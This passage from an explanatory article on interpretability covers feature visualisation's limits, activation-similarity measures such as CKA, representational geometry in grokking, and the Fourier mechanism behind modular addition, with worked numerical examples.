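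Passing the check would not make a picture trustworthy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Visualising a unit that detects only grass might produce a realistic picture of a cow in a field. The network would process this picture much like the photographs, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the unit had learned to detect cows.

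### What knowing the maximum guarantees

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well anyone can predict a unit's activation $f(x)$ on a new input $x$ from feature visualisation alone, even if the visualisation is perfect. At best, feature visualisation finds the input with the highest activation, the input with the lowest, and the two activations $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$.

There is a trivial strategy, which is to guess the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ every time. This is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that for neural networks in general, no strategy can guarantee anything better. For any unit $f$ and any prediction rule, there is another possible unit $f'$ with exactly the same four values, for which the rule's prediction $\hat f$ satisfies

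$$\max_x\,\bigl|f'(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof uses two simple functions that vary along a straight line from the input with the lowest activation to the input with the highest. One stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs to the maximum. The other starts climbing immediately, reaches the maximum at halfway and stays there. Both have the same visualisation, but at the halfway point one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so any single guess of the activation there must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

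Knowing more about the function helps little. Knowing that it is convex (bowl-shaped), for example, only reduces the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter. Of the function types that Geirhos and colleagues examined, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input variable could always be predicted exactly, and an image classifier's input has many thousands of variables.

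The two functions in the proof could be the same unit before and after a learning transition. The unit's pictures would be identical even though its response to some inputs had gone from the lowest possible to the highest. Identical pictures therefore cannot prove that a unit has stayed the same. The same is true of a few top-activating photographs, since two functions can agree on their highest points and differ elsewhere.

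This is a worst-case result that assumes the observer knows nothing about the training data or about which functions training tends to produce. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how often real units behave like them. Pictures could still be a good guide to most units in practice, but experiments would have to show this.

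### Can people predict a unit's response from its pictures?

Borowski and colleagues tested this with people. Each participant saw reference images for a channel of Inception-V1, either optimised pictures or real photographs that activated it extremely strongly or weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised pictures and 92% with real photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and almost four seconds faster when they answered correctly. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants in this experiment saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% with an optimised picture and 73% with a photograph. A before-and-after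 comparison with one picture per checkpoint gives the viewer about as little information.

These results may overstate how informative both kinds of image are, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation. Real photographs might also seem to have an unfair advantage, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural inputs, and the same is true when explaining most learning transitions. But they caution that their task does not measure how useful the pictures are for comparing different networks, and two checkpoints are in effect two different networks.

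The main argument for optimised pictures is that they separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If the unit responds to a dog's eye, covering the eye should reduce the activation much more than covering the dog's back, and someone who has learned this from the optimised pictures should choose the copy where the eye is visible.

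The experiment used 323 online participants and two of the researchers as experts. Online participants chose correctly about 67% of the time with optimised pictures, and 66–67% with photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimised pictures. With no reference images, they chose correctly 60% of the time. Choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible gave 63%. The optimised pictures contain some information about causes, but the results don't show that they contain more than photographs do. The mixture did no better, so the experiment doesn't support the common advice to use both. The square patches may have been too crude to isolate some features, so a more precise intervention might still reveal an advantage.

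Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the first kind of task on a much larger scale, with 767 units in nine networks and more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than optimised pictures in every network. For two of the networks, they also made the task slightly harder by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy then fell close to chance with optimised pictures and also dropped sharply with photographs.

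The result on the harder task is the most worrying for anyone studying a learning transition. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than almost all others, yet the pictures barely helped people recognise it. A transition may consist mainly of changes in how a unit responds to much more typical inputs. None of these experiments asked people to judge whether a unit had changed between checkpoints, so people could be more or less accurate at that task.

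Optimised pictures were significantly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50. This suggests that if a network becomes more robust during a learning transition, its pictures might become clearer for that reason alone, and a viewer could mistake a clearer picture for a new feature.

### Top-activating examples can mislead too

Photographs did better in these experiments, but work on language models shows that comparing only the real inputs that activate a unit most can mislead when those inputs come from too narrow a source.

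*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines which sentences, from a large set, most strongly activate a chosen neuron in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. For many neurons, the top sentences within one dataset shared a clear pattern that suggested a meaning for the neuron, but the pattern often changed with the dataset. For example, the top sentences for neuron 221 from a set of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences did not support an interpretation of the neuron in terms of song titles.

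*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), which reviews the work, reports that annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, so the effect was not confined to a few odd neurons. The original paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences. Sentences from each dataset clustered together in that space, so the most extreme sentences in two datasets could be extreme for different reasons. The survey adds that some directions in the space kept a consistent meaning across datasets, so the search for features isn't hopeless.

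This mistake is easy to make when studying fine-tuning. Suppose a researcher collects a neuron's top examples for the original model from general web text, and for the fine-tuned model from the customer-service conversations used to tune it. The neuron might seem to have switched from sports reports to apologies even if none of its weights had changed. The researcher should use the same broad collection of examples for both checkpoints. Using the same narrow collection for both would avoid this false change but might hide a real one. If the collection contained no apologies, for instance, the researcher would not see that the neuron had begun to respond to them.

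### Better pictures and more modest claims

Most of the evidence above concerns the 2017 recipe, and later methods may do better. The human experiments did not include MACO (2023) or VITAL (2025). Fel and colleagues report that MACO needs only two random alterations during optimisation, cropping and added noise, while the older recipe needed a dozen or so on some networks. This leaves researchers fewer settings to adjust between checkpoints. MACO also produces a map of the regions that had the most influence during optimisation, which can stop viewers from reading meaning into unimportant parts of the picture.

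These are real improvements, but a more natural picture is not necessarily more faithful. One of Fel and colleagues' scores rates a picture by how closely it resembles real images of its class, so the cow in a field would score well. Their scores also apply only to output classes, whereas studies of learning transitions often examine hidden units. Better optimisation does not avoid the theorem either, because the theorem already assumes that the optimiser finds the true maximum. Geirhos and colleagues suggest either abandoning activation maximisation or building networks whose structure makes the pictures more informative. As preliminary support for the second option, they found that people understood units somewhat better when the direction of steepest ascent changed little over the first steps of optimisation, but another measure of the optimisation path's straightness showed no such relationship.

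The other reply is to rely less on the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other methods. In the digit classifier, a series of pictures in which loops appear around step 4,000 would be a good reason to suspect that a loop detector formed then, but the researcher would still have to test that suspicion on real digits. This seems the right use for the pictures, because in the human experiments optimised pictures gave useful information but rarely enough to establish what a unit responds to.

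### Comparing variation within and between checkpoints

A change suggested by the pictures is worth pursuing, even as a hypothesis, only if pictures from different checkpoints differ more than repeated pictures from the same checkpoint. For this test, each picture should start from its own random noise. Sharing the noise between checkpoints is useful for viewing a series, but it can make the pictures look more alike than they otherwise would. The researcher also needs a measure of difference, and comparing pixels works badly because the same loop may appear in a different place each time. One option is to run all the pictures through a single separate network and compare its activations, averaged over positions.

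Let $W$ be the average difference between two pictures from the same checkpoint, and $B$ the average difference between two pictures from different checkpoints. If the unit hasn't changed, $B-W$ should be close to zero. Subtracting $W$ also protects against mistaking a polysemantic neuron for one that has changed. A neuron whose pictures show cats and cars at both checkpoints will have a large $W$, so an occasional cat-to-car difference between checkpoints will not make $B-W$ large.

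To judge whether $B-W$ is large enough, the researcher can recalculate it for every way of splitting the pictures into two equal groups, regardless of checkpoint. With five pictures per checkpoint, there are 126 such splits. If the actual split by checkpoint gives the largest value, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 126. With three pictures per checkpoint there are only ten splits, so even a perfect separation could arise by chance one time in ten. Testing many units requires a stricter threshold, since about 50 of 1,000 unchanged units would pass a 5% test by chance.

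A difference that passes this test may still be ordinary drift, so the researcher should also calculate $B-W$ over an equally long stretch of training in which behaviour stayed the same. Repeats share any bias in the visualisation method, so it is worth running the comparison again with a different method. Anyone describing the pictures should not know which checkpoint each came from.

Finally, the researcher can run the later pictures through the earlier checkpoint. If the picture optimised for the earlier checkpoint activates the unit there at 10.0 and the later picture activates it at 9.9, the unit already responded to the supposedly new pattern. A low activation is harder to interpret, because the later picture may contain fine detail that activates the unit only with the later weights. The researcher should therefore also run the later checkpoint's top-activating photographs through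 the earlier one, since photographs aren't optimised for either checkpoint.

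## What does comparing activations on the same inputs reveal?

Researchers can learn how a network responds to ordinary inputs by comparing the two checkpoints' activations directly, without feature visualisations. This avoids artefacts from the visualisation optimiser, but the result depends heavily on the measure. A measure of single units can show a large change between checkpoints while a measure of the whole layer shows none.

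The inputs should be held out from training, because activations on memorised examples may change for reasons unrelated to the new ability. They should also include some on which the network's behaviour did not change. If the digit classifier's activations changed as much on 1s and 7s as on 4s and 9s, the change is not specific to telling 4s from 9s.

### Measuring a single unit

Let $a_i$ be a unit's activation on input $i$ at the earlier checkpoint and $a'_i$ its activation on the same input at the later one, with bars for averages over all $n$ inputs. The simplest measure is the difference in mean activation,

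$$\Delta = \bar a' - \bar a .$$

$\Delta$ shows whether a unit has become more active overall, but not which inputs it responds to. In a set with equal numbers of 4s and 9s, a unit that switched from responding to 4s to responding just as strongly to 9s would have a $\Delta$ of about zero.

The unit's correlation with its earlier self would reveal the switch:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(a'_i-\bar a')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a'_i-\bar a')^2}} .$$

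If the unit's activations rise and fall on the same inputs as before, $r$ is close to 1, even if every activation has doubled. A low $r$ shows that the unit's pattern of responses has changed, but not what the new pattern is.

Selectivity connects the change to a named property. For a class $C$, such as 4s, one version is

$$s_C = \frac{\bar a_C - \bar a_{\text{rest}}}{\sigma},$$

the unit's mean activation on the class minus its mean on all other inputs, divided by the standard deviation of its activations. The change in selectivity is the later value minus the earlier one. The researcher has to choose the class in advance, so this measure cannot detect a property that nobody thought to label.

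### Measuring a whole layer

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed what became a standard measure for whole layers, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put the earlier activations in a table $X$ with one row per input and one column per unit, and the later ones in a table $Y$ with the rows in the same order. Subtract each column's average. The linear version of CKA is then

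$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The numerator compares every earlier unit with every later one, so the comparison doesn't require matching units first. Each entry of the table $XX^{\top}$ measures how similarly the layer responds to two inputs, and CKA equivalently measures how well this table matches $YY^{\top}$. *POUR* (2025) proves that the score depends only on these pairwise similarities. It therefore stays at 1 if the network multiplies all its activations by the same number or rotates them in activation space.

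An older family of methods uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for weighted combinations of the earlier units that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations of the later ones. Plain CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear change, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Kornblith and colleagues showed that no measure with this property can give a meaningful similarity when the layer has more dimensions than there are inputs, because some linear map will usually turn one set of activations exactly into the other, however unrelated they are. Two variants, SVCCA and PWCCA, give more weight to the important directions. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022) describes a test in which CKA identified corresponding layers in different networks better than CCA, SVCCA or PWCCA did.

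### A rotation that changes every unit

Suppose a layer has two units and a researcher tests it on four pictures, a thick and a thin 4 and a thick and a thin 9. The activations are:

| Picture | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Thick 4 | 1 | 1 | √2 | 0 |
| Thin 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| Thick 9 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −√2 |
| Thin 9 | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

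At the earlier checkpoint, unit 1 separates 4s from 9s and unit 2 separates thick strokes from thin ones. Training then rotates the activations by 45 degrees and flips the sign of unit 2.

Both units have a mean activation of 0 before and after, so $\Delta$ is 0. The first unit's correlation with its earlier self is

$$r=\frac{\sqrt2+0+0+\sqrt2}{2\times 2}\approx 0.71,$$

and the second unit's is −0.71. Unit 1's selectivity for 4s falls from 2 to 1.41, while unit 2's rises from 0 to 1.41. For CKA, the four entries of $X^{\top}Y$ each have size $2\sqrt2$, so the numerator is 32. The two norms in the denominator are each $4\sqrt2$, so their product is also 32 and CKA is exactly 1.

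These results are consistent because the measures capture different properties of the activations. The mean shows that neither unit became more active overall, while the correlation shows that each unit now responds to a different mixture of pictures. CKA shows that the arrangement of the four pictures has not changed. They still form the same square in activation space, and the distance between the centre of the 4s and the centre of the 9s is still 2.

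Unit 2 has learned to tell 4s from 9s, but a researcher who reported only this would give a misleading account of the network, because the layer could separate the two digits equally well before. A researcher who looked only at CKA might miss a change that can affect later layers. If the next layer still used only unit 1 to identify the digit, it would now receive 0 for both the thin 4 and the thick 9 and could not tell them apart. A CKA of 1 means that the same information is available in the same arrangement, but the network's behaviour also depends on how later layers use it.

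### The correspondence problem

Correlating a unit with its earlier self assumes that unit 1 at one checkpoint corresponds to unit 1 at the other. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out that hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence. Units in two checkpoints from one run are easier to match, since the later weights developed from the earlier ones and a unit often keeps its role for a while, but training doesn't guarantee this. A unit can take over another's role, or a feature can move from one unit to a direction spanning several units.

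One response is to match each later unit with the earlier unit it correlates with most. This works if units have swapped places, but it fails in the rotation example, where later unit 1 has a correlation of 0.71 with both earlier units, so neither is a better match. Another response is to find the rotation (allowing sign flips) that brings the two sets of activations closest together, apply it, and examine the differences that remain. In the example, none would remain. This method removes any change that a rotation can explain, but if the next layer depends on particular units, the rotation itself may have changed the behaviour.

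CKA avoids the matching problem by comparing pairs of inputs instead of pairs of units. But it gives one number for the layer and doesn't identify which feature changed. Crosscoders instead learn one dictionary of features for both checkpoints.

### What CKA can miss or exaggerate

CKA can change a lot while a model's behaviour stays the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, explain why it is sensitive to outliers and to changes that leave the classes linearly separable (still divided by a flat boundary).

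Both problems appear if we change only one number in the table's "before" activations, raising unit 1's activation on the thick 4 from 1 to 10. A classifier that reads the digit from the sign of unit 1 still gives the same four answers, because none of the signs change, but CKA falls from 1 to 0.56. The pairwise form of CKA multiplies together similarities that already grow with the square of the activations, so one extreme input can outweigh many ordinary ones. The correlation between unit 1's activations before and after the change is 0.71, the same as for the rotation, although the two changes have little in common.

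Davari and colleagues also altered representations to change the CKA score while keeping the model's functional behaviour much the same. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that CKA falls steadily as a perturbation grows, even when the perturbation preserves linear separability. A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned something new.

A high CKA can be just as uninformative. If a layer has many more units than there are inputs, even unrelated activations get a high score. Random responses to any two inputs are nearly at right angles, so the tables of pairwise similarities that CKA compares look alike. For independent random activations with $d$ units and $n$ inputs, the expected score is roughly $d/(d+n)$, or about 0.91 with 1,000 units and 100 inputs. The score also applies only to the sampled inputs, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes,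 so a test set without 4s would reveal little about a change in how the network represents them.

A new feature can also be too small to affect the score much. Imagine that unit 1 separates 4s from 9s at both checkpoints, while unit 2 outputs 0 at the first checkpoint and separates thick strokes from thin ones at the second, with activations of 0.3 and −0.3. CKA between the two checkpoints is 0.996, even though the layer has gained a new feature that a later layer could use by giving it a large weight.

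### Large changes in the wrong feature

Features of equal importance can take up very different amounts of a layer's variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits contained an odd number of 1s. The networks had a separate output for each property, and by the end of training both outputs were perfectly accurate on new strings.

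To measure how strongly a layer represented a property $f$, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the layer's activations $\phi(x)$ from the property's value alone. With the mean activations subtracted, the share of variance that the property explains is

$$R_f^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f(x)-\phi(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2},$$

where $W$ is the best linear prediction. On average over ten random seeds, the easy property explained far more of the variance than the hard one. When they plotted one trained network's activations along the two directions of greatest variance, the strings fell into two clusters that depended entirely on the easy property. Someone looking at that plot could easily conclude that the network had never learned the hard one.

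The networks learned the easy property almost immediately, but the variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while performance on the hard property was improving fastest. If a researcher compared checkpoints from before and after that improvement and looked for the feature whose explained variance had grown most, they might well choose the easy property and mistakenly conclude that it was responsible for the new ability.

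Training order accounts for part of this bias. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still dominated. The gap disappeared only when they also counted every pattern of the four relevant digits as part of the hard property. A network can compute a complicated property through many intermediate steps, and these steps may account for variance that a search for the final answer misses. *Representation biases* (2025) makes the same argument about nonlinear features and cites similar biases in larger models trained on more naturalistic data. These findings are a good reason to check whether a small change in activations carries the new ability before dismissing it as noise.

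### Geometry and delayed generalisation

Some measures look specifically at how a layer arranges its classes. Researchers have used them to test whether features change at the moment of grokking, alongside a different quantity, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a network with one output $f$ and weights $\theta$, the kernel for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

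The neural tangent kernel describes how strongly a small training step on one input would change the network's output for another. If the kernel stays constant, the network behaves as if it were learning how to weight a fixed set of features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) explains that changes in the kernel reflect changes in the network's features. Researchers call these two regimes lazy and rich learning, and one theory is that grokking results from a switch from lazy to rich. On a strict reading of that theory, the features should begin to change when test performance does.

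Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, found a different order in image classification. The kernel moved significantly away from its initial state before test performance increased, so the networks were already learning features during the delay. Generalisation coincided instead with changes in the geometry of the activations, including a rapid increase in manifold capacity.

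The activations for all pictures of one digit can be pictured as a cloud of points. Manifold capacity is high when the clouds for different digits are compact and well separated, so that a linear boundary can divide them even if the researcher keeps only a few random dimensions of the space. Zheng and colleagues saw no sharp change in geometry when generalisation was not delayed, which makes it less likely that the jump happens in every training run.

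The finding is better evidence about when usable representations appear than about how the network produces them. A classifier's last layer has to separate these clouds with linear boundaries, so we should expect capacity and accuracy to rise together. The finding therefore doesn't show that the geometry caused the generalisation.

Later work suggests that this timing is not universal. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, split each network into an encoder $\phi$, which produces the final layer of activations, and a readout $W$, which turns them into answers:

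$$f(x)=W\phi(x).$$

The smallest number of random dimensions in which the class clouds stay separable at least half the time falls as capacity rises. In modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity (the parity of a few hidden digits in a long string), this number fell gradually. Depending on the task and architecture, about 20–80% of its total fall on training inputs, and 5–50% on test inputs, happened before test accuracy began to rise. The representation in these tasks therefore improved slowly, while behaviour changed abruptly.

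Chou and colleagues also fitted a fresh linear classifier to the frozen activations and compared its accuracy with the network's. If the fresh classifier does much better on new inputs, the network has useful features that its readout does not use. This check is helpful in any before-and-after comparison because a transition may happen in the readout while the features stay much the same.

Chou and colleagues applied these tests to the handwritten-digit example of grokking from *Omnigrok*, which uses unusually large initial weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. During the delay, the fresh classifier got worse and the clouds became harder to separate. Training was damaging the representation when an observer might have assumed it was slowly improving. With more standard training, both the damage and the delay disappeared. This shows that delayed generalisation on images can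 come from an unusual training setup. It doesn't refute Zheng and colleagues' earlier result, because Chou and colleagues did not retest those networks.

Other evidence also suggests that timing alone is not a reliable guide to cause. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), the activations of each class begin to cluster tightly before generalisation, but separate experiments show that networks can generalise without this clustering. Interventions provide stronger evidence of cause. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that directly altering the geometry of hidden representations made grokking up to 52 times faster in some settings, and that stronger interventions delayed or prevented it. This is evidence that geometry in general affects grokking, but it doesn't link the effect to a particular learned feature.

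### Combining distances with pictures

Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, used both activation comparison and feature visualisation on a small neural network. They studied whether learning a category produces categorical perception in people, and used the network to model the process. In categorical perception, members of different categories seem further apart, or members of the same category closer together, than their physical differences would suggest.

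The network learned to sort line drawings of fish into two invented species. The species differed in the tail, upper fin, side fin and mouth. Clusters of dots also varied but were irrelevant to the species. The network first learned to reproduce the drawings without labels, then received the species labels.

Pérez-Gay and colleagues measured the Euclidean distances between the network's activations for different drawings. If $D_B$ is the average distance between drawings from different species and $D_W$ the average distance within a species, the changes are

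$$\text{diff}_B=D_B^{\text{after}}-D_B^{\text{before}},\qquad
\text{diff}_W=D_W^{\text{after}}-D_W^{\text{before}}.$$

A positive $\text{diff}_B$ means the species have moved apart, and a negative $\text{diff}_W$ means each has become more compact. Both effects appeared as soon as the supervised phase began and did not change significantly afterwards.

The feature visualisations changed more slowly. Pérez-Gay and colleagues used gradient ascent to highlight the pixels that most activated a neuron in the last layer. At first these pixels covered a wide area, but over 30 epochs of supervised training they narrowed to the upper fin and the lower end of the tail. Almost every neuron in the last layer came to respond to one or both of these features. Neither of the other two relevant features maximised the activity of any single neuron.

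The pictures suggest that individual neurons kept changing after the species had separated, whereas the distances alone would have suggested that learning was over almost at once. The distances also could not show which parts of the fish the network was using. The pictures give a plausible but incomplete answer. All four features always changed together, so the network could classify every fish from one of them and did not need the side fin or the mouth. It might still have represented those two features across several neurons, which pictures of single neurons would miss.

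The evidence from this network is weak. Pérez-Gay and colleagues describe the network as a proof of concept. They deliberately overfitted it to a small set of drawings, which they say greatly accentuated the jump in distances. They judged the pictures by eye and published the series for only one neuron. The study usefully demonstrates how the two methods complement each other, but we shouldn't assume that distances will change before the pictures do in larger networks.

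The human half of the study is much better designed. Participants rated how different the two fish in a pair looked, on a scale from 1 to 9, before and after 200 training trials. About 40% of them learned the categories. Among these learners, ratings rose by an average of 1.52 points for pairs from different species and fell by 1.17 for pairs from the same species. Non-learners had the same number of trials and kind of feedback. Their within-species ratings barely changed, but their between-species ratings also rose, by about 0.45. Without the non-learners, the researchers would have attributed all 1.52 points to learning the categories, when some of the rise may come from seeing the fish repeatedly or from doing the rating task twice.

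Pérez-Gay and colleagues made a similar comparison with participants' brain recordings, splitting each learner's trials at the point where the learner reached 80% accuracy. Non-learners had no such point, so the researchers compared the first and second halves of their trials. An early visual response grew in the learners but showed no reliable change in the non-learners.

### Comparing with a period that has no transition

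Studies of neural networks need the same kind of control. The simplest is the baseline already mentioned, an equally long stretch of the same run in which behaviour did not change. Let $D$ be any measure of difference, such as $1-\text{CKA}$ or $1-r$. The useful quantity is

$$E = D_{\text{transition}}-D_{\text{control}}.$$

If CKA is 0.80 across 4,000 steps that include the transition and 0.82 across the 4,000 steps before it, $E$ is only 0.02, so most of the change in activations across the transition is probably ordinary drift.

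Even over periods of equal length, a network can change by different amounts for reasons unrelated to the transition. Weights usually move faster early in training and when the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is high, so it is best to use a control period on each side of the transition and check that the learning rate was similar. For fine-tuning, the control can be another copy of the original model, trained for the same number of steps on more of its original kind of data.

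A control period is also a problem for grokking, because the new mechanism may form during the delay, and subtracting the change over that period could remove part of the effect the researcher wants to explain. A small $E$ shows that the internals did not change unusually fast at the transition, but something relevant may still have formed earlier.

A separate run that never shows a delay avoids this problem, and Zheng et al. and Chou et al. both used such runs. But researchers have to change something to remove the delay. In one of Chou et al.'s modular addition experiments, the non-grokking network had a smaller output scale, a learning rate 20 times higher and more training data than the grokking one. Any of these differences could affect the activations directly, so this control works best alongside a control from the same run.

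The researcher should repeat the comparison over several random seeds and line up the runs by when the transition began instead of by step number. If one network grokked at step 5,000 and another at step 9,000, averaging their activation changes at each step would blur two sharp changes into one gradual one. Each run should count as one observation, however many units it contains, because units that trained together are not independent. If transitions made no difference, $E$ would be about as likely to be negative as positive in each run. The chance of a positive $E$ in every run would then be about one in eight with three seeds, but only about one in a thousand with ten.

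## What do individual neurons show about delayed generalisation in modular arithmetic?

Activation comparisons can show that a network changed more during a transition than at other times, but not how it computes its new answers. Researchers have come closest to explaining how for modular addition, where they have worked out nearly the whole computation of a small network, neuron by neuron, and followed it through training.

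In this task, the network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $P-1$, where $P$ is prime, and must give the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $P$. With $P=113$, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

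The modular arithmetic task has few enough possible inputs that researchers can record each neuron's activation on all of them. They don't have to guess how a neuron behaves from an optimised image or a few top-activating examples.

### From periodic neurons to an algorithm

When Nanda and colleagues plotted a neuron's activations on a grid, with $a$ along one side and $b$ along the other, they saw regular waves. One neuron's wave had a frequency of 42, so it completed 42 cycles as $a$ ran through its 113 values. Waves suit this task because they repeat, as remainders do.

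They concluded that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The network turns $a$ into the angle $\theta_a = w_k a$, which it represents by a cosine and a sine, and turns $b$ into $\theta_b = w_k b$ in the same way. Its attention heads and neurons multiply these values together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using identities such as

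$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ a raw score, or logit, of roughly

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$. Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

Take $P=5$, $a=3$ and $b=4$, so that the right answer is 2. If both possible frequencies have a strength of 1, the scores are:

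| Answer $c$ | $a+b-c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.31. Adding frequency 2 raises the right answer's score to 2 and brings every wrong answer's score to −0.5, because the wrong answers that score higher at one frequency score lower at the other.

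When $P$ is 113, a single frequency separates the correct answer from wrong ones by a much smaller margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990. The trained network relied on five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The evidence for this algorithm is unusually thorough. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using sines and cosines of one key frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The neurons' outgoing weights matched these frequencies. For instance, the 44 neurons with frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

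Nanda and colleagues tested the account by changing the network. Replacing the activations of all 433 neurons with their formulas left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the key frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each) from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing at random.

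Four other runs with different random seeds learned the same algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies that differed from run to run. A researcher looking for "the frequency-42 neuron" in another run might not find one, even though the network solves the task the same way.

This algorithm would have been hard to find from top-activating examples. A neuron that computed exactly $\cos(w_{42}(a+b))$ would respond most strongly to pairs whose sums are 0, 35, 78, 43 or 70 modulo 113. These numbers look unrelated, so a researcher could easily call the neuron polysemantic. The pattern becomes obvious only to someone who thinks to break the activations down into waves.

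### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm the trained network used, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. A quantity that tracks how far a mechanism has formed is called a progress measure. Chou and colleagues recount that earlier work had introduced the idea for sparse parity, using a measure based on that task's structure.

Let $L$ be the network's logits at some checkpoint, and $L_{\text{key}}$ the part of them made up of waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. The two main measures are

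$$\text{restricted loss}=\ell(L_{\text{key}}),\qquad \text{excluded loss}=\ell_{\text{train}}(L-L_{\text{key}}),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss calculated from the given logits and $\ell_{\text{train}}$ is the same loss on the training pairs only. (Restricted loss also keeps the constant term of the logits.)

Restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the key frequencies. If it is low, the new mechanism can already solve the task. Excluded loss measures how well the network does on its training pairs without those frequencies. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few will hardly affect it. If excluded loss rises, the network has begun to depend on the new mechanism even for pairs it had memorised.

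These measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network built its general solution during circuit formation, while training and test loss both stayed flat. Test loss dropped only during clean-up, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

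The modulus-5 example shows how a network can contain the right mechanism and still give the wrong answer. Suppose 3 + 4 was not in the training data. The Fourier mechanism gives the right answer a score of 2 and the others −0.5, so the restricted loss is 0.28, compared with 1.61 for guessing. But the memorised solution does not cover this pair and adds arbitrary scores, say an extra 4 for the answer 0. The total score for 0 is then 3.5, so the network gets the sum wrong and its loss is 1.75. If weight decay halves the memorised contribution while the Fourier mechanism stays the same, the score for 0 falls to 1.5, the network answers correctly, and the loss drops to 0.62.

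The same three phases appeared in the other four runs. All five had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and clean-up came at different times in each.

### What two checkpoints would have missed

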